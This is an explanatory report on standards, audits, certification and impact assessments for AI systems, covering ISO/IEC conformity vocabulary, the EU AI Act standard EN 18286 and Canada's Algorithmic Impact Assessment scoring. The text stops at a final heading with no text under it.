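# Standards, audits and impact assessments for AI systems, and the certification bodies that use them

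## What are testing, inspection, certification and accreditation, and why might they create trust in AI?

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Lifts and medical devices go through it, and company accounts go through something similar. Since about 2018, governments and standards organisations have proposed doing the same for AI systems. Experts would write a *standard* setting out what a good system has to do, and public or private bodies would check systems against it. A standard is a document agreed by a recognised body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

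Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the lead standard in a family published by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, applies that vocabulary to AI. In this vocabulary, a "specified requirement" is any stated need or expectation. It can be as vague as "treats applicants fairly" or as precise as a maximum error rate, and an assessment can find that it has not been met.

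### One hiring tool and the people who check it

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys it and interviews the top fifty.

A laboratory can *test* the tool, which means measuring one of its characteristics by a fixed procedure. Staff might feed in two thousand applications, swap the men's names for women's, run the set again and count how many places each applicant moves in the ranking. A laboratory that works to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, has to show that its methods suit the purpose and that its staff can carry them out. The test gives the supermarket a number, but somebody else has to set the threshold for whether that number is good enough.

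An *inspector*, working for a body that follows ISO/IEC 17020, visits the supermarket's personnel office, because a tool that does well in the laboratory can still do badly there. The inspector checks whether the recruiters ever look below fiftieth place, whether someone has switched on a filter that the maker never intended for this use, and whether the incoming CVs resemble the ones the laboratory used. Inspection leaves more room for professional judgement than testing does.

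An *auditor* here examines the management system of the company that makes the tool, including how the company collects training data, who approves a new release and what happens to complaints. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems. The word "audit" is broader, and covers any systematic, documented examination of evidence against set criteria. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) applies it to people, organisational units and technical systems.

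Auditing the company as well as testing the tool is useful because test results can go out of date. The maker may update the model after the laboratory tests it, or the mix of applicants may come to differ from the data the model was trained on. Medical device makers already undergo this kind of audit. CEN-CENELEC explained that software cannot be tested exhaustively, so assessors under the older EU device rules expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for review. The newer rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC knew of no maker of software devices that had chosen another route. A well-run company can still ship a poor tool, so the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Germany's national standards body, DIN, and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE, recommended both product tests and process tests.

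A *certification body* weighs the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. The body itself must meet ISO/IEC 17065 if it certifies products, processes or services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 if it certifies management systems. The difference matters to the supermarket because a management system certificate covers the maker's procedures but not how well the tool ranks people. CEN-CENELEC named ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems, the class subject to the EU AI Act's main requirements.

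Finally, the *accreditation body*, which works to ISO/IEC 17011, judges whether the laboratory, the inspection body and the certification body are competent and impartial. It never examines the hiring tool. In the EU, a national body with public authority does this job, and CEN-CENELEC's report describes accreditation as the "last level of public control" in the system. So when the maker advertises a test by an accredited laboratory, "accredited" describes only the laboratory, and the tool may have performed badly in the test.

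Assessments also differ in who carries them out. In *first-party* assessment the maker's own engineers check the tool. In *second-party* assessment the customer, here the supermarket, checks it. In *third-party* assessment a body independent of both does. Testing, inspection and auditing can take any of these forms, but in the ISO vocabulary certification is always third-party. The third party can be a private company, as many certification bodies are, and the maker usually pays it.

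### Why a certificate might be worth something

The usual argument for certification is economic. Before buying the tool, the supermarket cannot tell how well it ranks applicants. It may not be able to tell afterwards either, because the good applicants it turned away now work somewhere else. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens to a market when buyers cannot judge quality, using second-hand cars as his example.

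Suppose half the hiring tools on sale are good, each worth €100,000 to a buyer and costing its maker €70,000. The other half are poor, each worth €20,000 and costing €10,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, €60,000. At that price, makers of good tools lose €10,000 on every sale, so they stop selling them. Buyers work out that only poor tools are left, and the price falls to €20,000. Buyers can no longer get good tools, even though they would have paid enough to cover the cost if they could identify them.

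If a certification body charges €10,000 and passes only good tools, buyers will pay €100,000 for a certified tool, and its maker will make a profit of €20,000 after the fee. DIN describes this idea in a heading as "making high quality AI recognizable".

A certificate can sell and still do very little for the market if too many poor tools pass. Suppose the certifier passes one poor tool in four. Applying gives the maker of a poor tool a one-in-four chance of selling for €80,000 more. That chance is worth €20,000 on average and the fee is only €10,000, so all the makers of poor tools apply. Once buyers realise this, they will pay only €84,000 for a certified tool, and the profit on a good tool shrinks to €4,000. If more than a third of the poor tools passed, the makers of good tools would leave the market again.

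The argument needs four things to hold, and AI makes trouble for each of them.

A meaningful standard has to measure what buyers care about. DIN and DKE gave the example of machine translation, where developers score systems by BLEU, a measure of how closely the output matches the word sequences in human translations. The best systems in 2020 scored just over 45 out of 100. But BLEU doesn't measure how serious an error is, and one misplaced "not" can reverse the meaning of a witness statement. The problem is worse for the hiring tool. If the standard measures agreement with past recruiters' decisions, a tool can score well by copying their prejudices. Mökander and colleagues listed turning vague concepts into verifiable criteria among their most important requests to the drafters of the EU law.

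Accreditation exists to ensure that certifiers are competent, but an accreditation body can judge a certifier's competence at AI testing only if somebody has settled what competent AI testing looks like. In 2020 DIN and DKE reported that reliable quality criteria and test procedures for AI were still lacking.

Trust in an assessment depends partly on the assessor's independence. A maker that chooses and pays its certifier can pick a lenient one, and a maker that checks its own system has a more obvious conflict of interest. Mökander and colleagues wanted stronger institutional safeguards wherever the draft EU law relied on providers' internal checks. A later position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, is subtitled "Strengthening Independent and Participatory Oversight".

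In the example, a poor maker who applies to the lax certifier can expect to gain €10,000 as long as buyers still pay the full price. A fine of €40,000 for each false certificate would cancel that gain if every false certificate were discovered. If only one in four were, the fine would have to be €160,000. False certificates for hiring tools seem hard to detect, because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were turned down. The certifier can also be penalised, through liability or the loss of accreditation, which may work better because it gives the certifier a reason to be strict.

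People can also accept an AI product that does not deserve their trust, because a certificate they believe will raise acceptance whether or not it is true. In 2018 the German government wrote that it wanted people to have a "justified level of confidence" in AI products, which is a more demanding aim than acceptance. In 2020 DIN and DKE put more emphasis on acceptance, arguing that without good tests the benefits of AI would stay unclear because people would not accept it.

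### Where the proposal came from

The German Federal Government put audits, impact assessments and standards into one plan early on, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). It said only that it "examines the possibility" of setting up or expanding government agencies or "private-sector auditing institutions" to verify algorithmic decisions and so prevent improper use, discrimination and harm to society. For this purpose, auditing standards "are to be introduced" and standards for impact assessments developed. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what someone will do about it. The government also wanted the power to make companies disclose every element of a decision process to these monitoring bodies, without requiring them to reveal trade secrets.

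The German text of that passage, as printed by the Bundestag, refers to "staatlichen Stellen und privaten Prüfinstitutionen" (state bodies and private institutions that test or examine) and does not use the phrase "certification bodies". Reading this as a plan for certification bodies goes further than the government did, because an institution can examine a system and report on it without issuing a certificate. The government also saw writing standards as mainly the private sector's job, and it promised a roadmap together with DIN.

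Plans for certification soon followed. The *White paper* from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, came with a plan to publish an inspection catalogue by early 2020 and then start certifying AI applications, with the federal IT security office taking part. Some 300 experts worked on the DIN and DKE roadmap, which came out in November 2020. Of its five recommendations, the one with "the highest priority" was a national programme called "Trusted AI", which would develop reproducible tests and build a certification scheme on them. DIN and DKE hoped it would be the first of its kind in the world.

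A month later the German Federal Government (2020) updated its strategy and took up the roadmap. The update placed AI standards within what Germans call the quality infrastructure, which comprises measurement science, standards, accreditation, conformity assessment and market surveillance. It also included a plan for a central public body to certify or otherwise assess any AI that the security authorities use for public security tasks. The OECD's review of AI in Germany lists an Algorithm Assessment Centre for Authorities and Organizations with Security Tasks, which is probably the resulting body.

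The second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), to which more than 570 experts contributed, moved certification to the top of its six recommendations. It called for a "horizontal" certification programme for trustworthy AI that would apply across all industries. In 2018 the government wanted audits to protect people from discrimination and misuse, whereas the 2022 foreword recommends certification for the investment security, legal certainty, interoperability and market share it offers companies. The two aims can be compatible, but a scheme that benefits companies will not automatically protect people from discrimination and misuse.

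The EU AI Act now largely determines who must check what. The German Federal Government's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a bill that reached the Bundestag in March 2026, is meant to implement the Act in Germany.

### The three promised benefits

Legal certainty, interoperability and IT security recur as benefits in these documents. The 2018 strategy presents them separately, with IT security among the goals for competitiveness, legal certainty among the goals for responsible use, and interoperability in the chapter on standards. The 2022 foreword credits standards and certification with legal certainty and interoperability, but omits IT security from that sentence. Each benefit needs a definition precise enough to check.

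*Legal certainty* means knowing in advance what satisfies the law. The maker of the hiring tool has it if, before the first sale, its lawyers can say which tests and documents will be enough. A standard helps most when a law gives it legal effect. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority can still show otherwise. The German Federal Government had this legal effect in mind when it wrote of "court-proof presumption effects". A certificate against some other standard may be good evidence of care, but it doesn't create this presumption.

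*Interoperability* has two easily confused meanings, and a tool can have either kind without the other. The technical meaning is that systems from different makers work together, so that the ranking tool can read what the supermarket's personnel software sends it. DIN and DKE's first recommendation of 2020 used this meaning when it asked for shared data models so that AI systems along a supply chain could exchange data automatically. Their example was factory machines whose makers use different words for the same things. A common language for describing concepts lets one machine's terms be matched to another's. The other meaning concerns the results of assessment. A certificate from Germany is interoperable in this sense if a buyer or regulator in Japan accepts it without repeating the assessment, which depends largely on agreements between accreditation bodies.

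*IT security* means protecting a system and its data against manipulation, theft and disruption. In 2020 the government described it as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems over their whole life cycle. An applicant might hide text in a CV to push it up the hiring tool's ranking, or an attacker might extract earlier applicants' records from the trained model. DIN and DKE used the term more broadly in 2020, when they proposed an "umbrella standard" for IT security that would combine security with safety and privacy and add aspects specific to AI. The narrower meaning is more useful for judging certificates, because a tool can be secure against attackers and still rank women below equally qualified men.

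## Who writes AI standards, and what do the standards demand?

A certificate's value depends on what the standard behind it requires, and a handful of bodies write most of the standards that matter for AI. ISO and IEC work through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST issued this voluntary guidance itself after public consultation, without a vote by national standards bodies.

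European law recognises three organisations that can write harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, to write the standards for the AI Act. It did not send this request to ETSI, which has its own committee on securing AI.

JTC 21 can adopt an international standard whole, and the European Commission prefers this when the standard fits the law. But the Commission found that SC 42's management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, uses a different concept of "risk" from the Act and has different aims. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new quality management standard, EN 18286.

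### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

EN 18286 is the first standard for the AI Act to go through the whole procedure. The European Commission described most of that procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission, which sent the first one in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matches the final text. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and civil society.

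Experts then write the draft. They join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and meet in working groups. Working Group 2, led by a convenor from the association Small Business Standards, took on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Seven Commission officials are observers on the committee. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't vote or write any of the text.

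The draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out to public enquiry in October 2025. During an enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body. The experts work through the comments, and the members of CEN and CENELEC, which are the national bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, hold a formal vote. Voting on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July as the date of adoption. Every member then has to adopt the text unchanged as a national standard.

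A published standard has legal effect in the EU only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks whether the standard satisfies the Act and the Commission's own request. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, which triggered the presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

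### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything". Most of the standard's requirements are organisational. They set out how a provider of high-risk AI should run itself so that its systems meet the Act, particularly Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system.

The October 2025 CEN draft uses "quality" to mean only that a system fulfils its regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. A hiring tool could therefore fully meet the CEN draft's meaning of quality even if recruiters found it slow and annoying.

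Clause 4 contains most of the legal content. The maker of the hiring tool would have to work out which legal requirements apply to the tool, decide which of its products the quality system covers, and write a compliance strategy. The strategy must cover the Act's seven groups of essential requirements: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and cybersecurity. It must also cover data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

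Clauses 5 to 7 cover management, including the quality policy, responsibilities, measurable objectives, resources, staff competence and communication. Clause 8 covers the product from inception through design to verification and validation. In the draft, verification means showing that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements suit its intended purpose. Clause 8 also has separate parts on data management and environmental sustainability.

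Clause 9 applies once the tool is in use. It covers changes to the system, monitoring after sale, incident reports, failures to meet requirements, and the supply chain, which matters if the maker has built its tool on another company's language model. The definition of "serious incident", taken from the Act, includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If the maker discovers that its tool has been illegally marking down women, it may therefore have to report the problem as well as fix it. Clause 10 requires the maker to review how well these processes work and improve them.

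A company that already has a quality system, such as a maker of medical devices, can build the requirements into it instead of creating a second one. Annexes match the clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

The draft is much less specific about what the AI system itself must achieve. For each essential requirement, the provider can show compliance by using harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solution. The draft's example of the last option is a fall detector whose maker relies on a method it developed internally after an in-depth risk assessment. This freedom is understandable because most of the other harmonised standards do not exist yet, but it means that two makers of hiring tools could both follow EN 18286 and measure accuracy in ways that nobody can compare.

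Fundamental rights get similar treatment. A note says that verifying whether the provider has controlled a risk to rights "can include" consulting the people affected or groups that speak for them, testing in real conditions, having independent experts review the system, or asking the bodies that enforce those rights. In standards language, "can" expresses a possibility, and only "shall" creates a requirement. The annex on consulting people about their rights is also informative, so a company can ignore it and still conform.

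### Process clauses and threshold clauses

In a hypothetical standard for hiring tools, a process clause might require the provider to set a maximum gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the shortlist, justify that maximum, and test the tool against it. A threshold clause might instead require that the gap not exceed five percentage points.

A tool with a gap of twelve points would fail the threshold clause. It would pass the process clause if its maker had set the limit at fifteen points and written a justification that the assessor accepted. An assessor can reject a missing or absurd justification, but the standard contains no number to cite against one that is merely generous.

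CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It prescribes a process for setting the criteria, identifying hazards, estimating their risks, applying controls in a set order of preference, and judging the risk that remains. The approach comes from product safety. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer.

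Other medical device standards do set numerical limits. ISO 15197, which covers home blood glucose meters for people with diabetes, requires 95% of a meter's readings to be within 15% of the laboratory value at ordinary and high glucose levels. A committee could agree on that figure because all these meters do the same job, a laboratory can establish the correct reading, and doctors know roughly how large an error would lead a patient to take the wrong dose.

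A general AI standard has none of these advantages. Suppose JTC 21 required every high-risk system to be 95% accurate. If one person in a hundred in a screening programme has skin cancer, software that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, so it would pass while missing every cancer. A hiring tool could reach 95% agreement with past recruiters by copying their prejudices.

The problem remains even with a better measure. The committee could require screening software to find 95% of cancers. In a group of 10,000 people with 100 cancers, a system might find 95 of them and also raise 990 false alarms. If it were set to flag fewer people, it might raise only 99 false alarms but find only 70 cancers. The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If a doctor takes a second look, 990 false alarms may be tolerable, but they would not be if each one led to surgery. The provider can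 often know what will follow an alarm, but people writing a standard for all sectors can't.

There is a good technical case for process clauses in the general standards, but they let the company that sells the system decide how much harm is acceptable. Medical evidence can at least inform that decision for risks to health. There is much less evidence on interference with rights, and the risk management draft covers the criteria for such cases in another informative annex. Narrower standards, such as ones for hiring tools or credit scoring, could set thresholds, as the standard for glucose meters does. This would require many more standards from a system that is struggling to deliver them in ten areas.

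The European Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. It also calls for requirements that concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last criterion, since competence and resources are a large part of its subject, but the Commission still cited one, EN 18286. The drafts on risk management and accuracy will be a harder case because they deal with the system's own behaviour.

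### The other standards, and why they are late

EN 18286 was the only requested standard ready by the summer of 2026. The risk management draft, prEN 18228 (the "pr" marks a draft), reached public enquiry in May. The national editions of the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), are both dated 1 July 2026. The programme also includes texts on accuracy and robustness, on datasets and on conformity assessment, and there is no sign that CEN and CENELEC had published a final version of any of them by early December.

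EN 18286 requires a provider to have a strategy for accuracy and for data, but refers to harmonised standards that the provider can't yet buy. The risk management draft likewise depends on the logging draft, which it cites under an older title that also covered transparency and human oversight.

The first request set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed partly because it began work before the law was settled. The European Commission noted in its second request that the first had supported only a proposal for a regulation, so the experts were translating legal requirements that could still change. International standards were also less useful than the committee might have hoped, as ISO/IEC 42001 shows. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what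 each one covered. The problem with detail probably comes from the difficulty over thresholds, since experts who can't agree on a number tend to write something vaguer.

The average European standard takes six years, according to a Commission estimate reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). EN 18286 reached the Official Journal a little over three years after the first request, which was still too slow for the Act's original timetable.

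In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft approved at the enquiry stage could be published without a separate formal vote. EN 18286 still had a formal vote. Skipping the vote saves time, but it removes national bodies' chance to reject a text after seeing how the experts handled the comments.

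The EU's amending law of July 2026, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

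### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Its legal argument relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it held that the public interest requires their disclosure. If these standards are law, the group argued, people should be able to find out who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working papers, and introduce rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Weizenbaum Institute's position paper similarly calls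 for independent and participatory oversight.

Process clauses change this objection but don't answer it. When a committee declines to set a limit on discrimination, it leaves providers to decide how much is acceptable, and companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in making that decision themselves.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter that put detailed questions to the European Commission and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has to monitor the drafting closely and check the result before citing it in the Official Journal. But it described standardisation as a private, consensus-based activity and said it had no power to interfere in the technical content. On openness, it argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover drafts, agendas or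 minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

The reply is weakest on who the experts are, because the Commission had no official figures. Its officials can see on the committee's online platform which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs that expert. The best evidence it could offer was a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That doesn't refute the complaint, because an independent may be a consultant to large technology companies, which is what Corporate Europe Observatory wants disclosed. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence in a process that lasts for years, because charities usually can't afford to pay somebody to attend every meeting, as large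 companies can.

The posts held in the committee are better evidence of participation. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work. EU grants to these four organisations average about €4.2 million a year in total and have to cover every field of standardisation, from toys to batteries. The Commission acknowledged that the cost and length of the process remain obstacles for them.

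The Commission also argued that the rules for its expert groups would not work here. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI, along with its technical knowledge. This is a good argument against requiring the declaration, but it doesn't apply to publishing a list of experts and their employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing a list would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model.

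Outsiders get some information. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), for instance, announced a plenary meeting in Copenhagen and promised a report on its outcomes. A newsletter does not replace minutes, however, and in April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission that important issues about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She pointed out that the Court of Justice had not yet decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

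In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more transparent, and she added a series of suggestions. The headline of her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), gives the suggestions more prominence than the finding.

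The Ombudsman ruled against Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about the Commission's conduct. The Ombudsman examines EU institutions and doesn't rule on whether a private committee has a fair balance of members, and the public still has no list of members from which to judge. The decision came six weeks after EN 18286 had acquired its legal effect.

New legislation may do more than the suggestions. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness reported that it would strengthen the duty of standards organisations to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, set transparency requirements for the process, and give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law. It would also set clearer deadlines and allow interim texts to support conformity, to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to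 four. Wider participation may conflict with this faster schedule, since it usually takes longer. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation.

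## What does an AI impact assessment establish, and who checks it?

Under EN 18286, the provider of a hiring tool decides how much harm is acceptable. An impact assessment requires an organisation to record and explain such a decision for a particular use of a system and the people it affects.

An impact assessment differs from a laboratory test, such as swapping the names on CVs, because it considers where and how a tool is used. Suppose two supermarkets buy the same hiring tool with the same test report. One is in a city where a rejected applicant can try ten other shops, and the other is the main employer in a small town. A wrong rejection does much more damage in the town, but the test report doesn't show this. To assess the impact, someone has to decide who counts as affected, how bad it is to lose a chance at a job, and which misuses of the tool are foreseeable. Tests can supply some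 of the facts, such as error rates, but most of these decisions are matters of judgement.

### The steps of ISO/IEC 42005

The main international guidance is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, requires organisations to do an impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives advice on how to do one.

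The supermarket in the small town would first set the scope of the assessment, which could be the ranking tool alone or the whole hiring process, including the recruiters who read the top fifty CVs. Assessing the whole process is more useful, because recruiters who never read past the fiftieth CV effectively reject everyone ranked lower. The supermarket would also decide when to do the assessment and who is responsible for it. Before starting, it would set thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses and choose the scales for rating impacts.

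Next, the assessment describes the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and the place and languages in which it will run. Language matters if half the applicants write their CVs in Polish and the maker trained the tool on English ones. The assessment then lists the people affected, starting with the applicants, who are affected directly. The guidance has a separate heading for other interested parties, which might include applicants' families.

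The supermarket then sets out benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse. A common method is to rate each harm for severity and likelihood. Suppose the team rates both from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ratings. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant scores 6 (severity 2, likelihood 3) and a leak of applicants' health details scores 4 (severity 4, likelihood 1), so the team deals with wrong rejections first. If it had rated the leak as slightly more likely, at 2, the leak would have scored 8 and come first, so the ranking is less objective than the numbers make it look.

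Benefits are also hard to weigh against harms because they often go to different people. A hiring tool may save recruiters a thousand hours a year while turning away forty people who would have done the job well, and there is no scale for deciding how many hours one of those jobs is worth.

The supermarket then chooses measures against the harms, analyses and records the results, and gets somebody with authority to approve them. After that it monitors the tool and reviews the assessment. ISO/IEC recommends repeating the assessment throughout a system's life.

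### How Canada turns the answers into a score

Canada's federal government has gone further than most in making impact assessment mechanical. Since April 2020, departments have had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making when they launch a new system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people or businesses. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even to systems that only help an officer who makes the final decision. For instance, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a tool that summarises medical and service records for staff deciding on disability benefits.

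The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments must complete. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a "raw impact score", from which the department deducts 15% if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into.

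Take an invented system that reads applications for a federal housing benefit and recommends whether to approve or refuse them. The department answers the questions and gets these scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 34 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

It also earns 55 of the 77 mitigation points, or 71%, which is too few for the deduction. The score is therefore 96 out of 169, or 57%, and the system is at Level III, "high impact".

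The level determines what the department must do next. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the number of expert reviewers. The rules on decisions and approval below come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that preceded the June 2025 amendment. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

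| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Human | Deputy Head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Human | Treasury Board |

At Level III, an officer must make the final decision on each housing application, and the department's most senior official must approve the system.

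Now suppose the team earns seven more mitigation points by improving its record-keeping and data checks. In an older version of the questionnaire, a single answer was worth up to two points, so this could take as few as four answers. The total is now 62 out of 77, just over 80%, so the department deducts 15% from 96, which leaves 81.6, or 48% of the maximum. The system drops to Level II, where it may refuse a family's application without an officer deciding the case. The improvements may have made the system safer without making the loss of a housing benefit any less serious.

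A reviewer might then object that the team understated the effects on applicants and the sensitivity of the data. If correcting those answers adds six points, the raw score rises to 102. The deduction lowers it to 86.7, or 51%, and the officer is needed again.

A department can also end up at a lower level because it doesn't know the answer to a question, since it must then select the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. If the original team didn't know the answers to questions that should have added twelve points, its score would drop from 96 to 84, which is just under 50% and falls in Level II.

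Scoring has advantages over free text. Departments answer the same questions, an outsider can recalculate the total, and a high score has consequences that the team can't avoid by arguing. But the total is only as reliable as the answers, which come from the team that wants to launch the system.

### Who checks the answers

Peer reviewers check the assessment for systems at Level II and above. Under the guide, they first compare its answers with the supporting documents to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They also review data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself, though they need not reproduce the model's results. The department has to publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live.

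The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and advises departments to look for experts outside their own organisation. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. The reviewers have no veto. Their report goes to the senior official in charge of the programme, who considers it before launch.

Peer review is the main check on whether the score is right, but systems at Level I, the lowest level, get none. A department can therefore avoid peer review by understating a system's risks enough to score it at Level I. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance with the directive in general, but that is not the same as an expert reading each form.

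Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for example, cover a model for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The department assessed it using an older version of the questionnaire. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, which has happened about 300,000 times a year since 2013. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the "no change" cases and assign officers to the rest. The department gave the system a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I.

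Some of the answers are hard to accept. The form lists 90% as the rate at which the model "accurately identifies" claims with no change. If this means that nine in ten closed cases needed no change, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 errors, some affecting people who were owed more money. If it means that the model finds nine in ten of the unchanged claims, the form gives no figure for wrongly closed cases. The department described the worst case as a person missing out on a higher benefit, yet it rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact" and answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable.

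The low rating could be right if a typical error costs someone a few dollars, but the form contains no evidence of that. Staff make random manual checks on claims that the model predicts will stay the same. They also recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but a client who doesn't know that money is missing has little reason to ask.

Two other answers seem to conflict. The department wrote that the model would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but later wrote that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions when required. It also used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog as its whole answer to six questions. Two of these were about why the effects on people's rights, and on their equality, dignity and privacy, would be small. A peer reviewer would probably have sent the form back, but the directive didn't require peer review at Level I.

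### Do assessments change anything?

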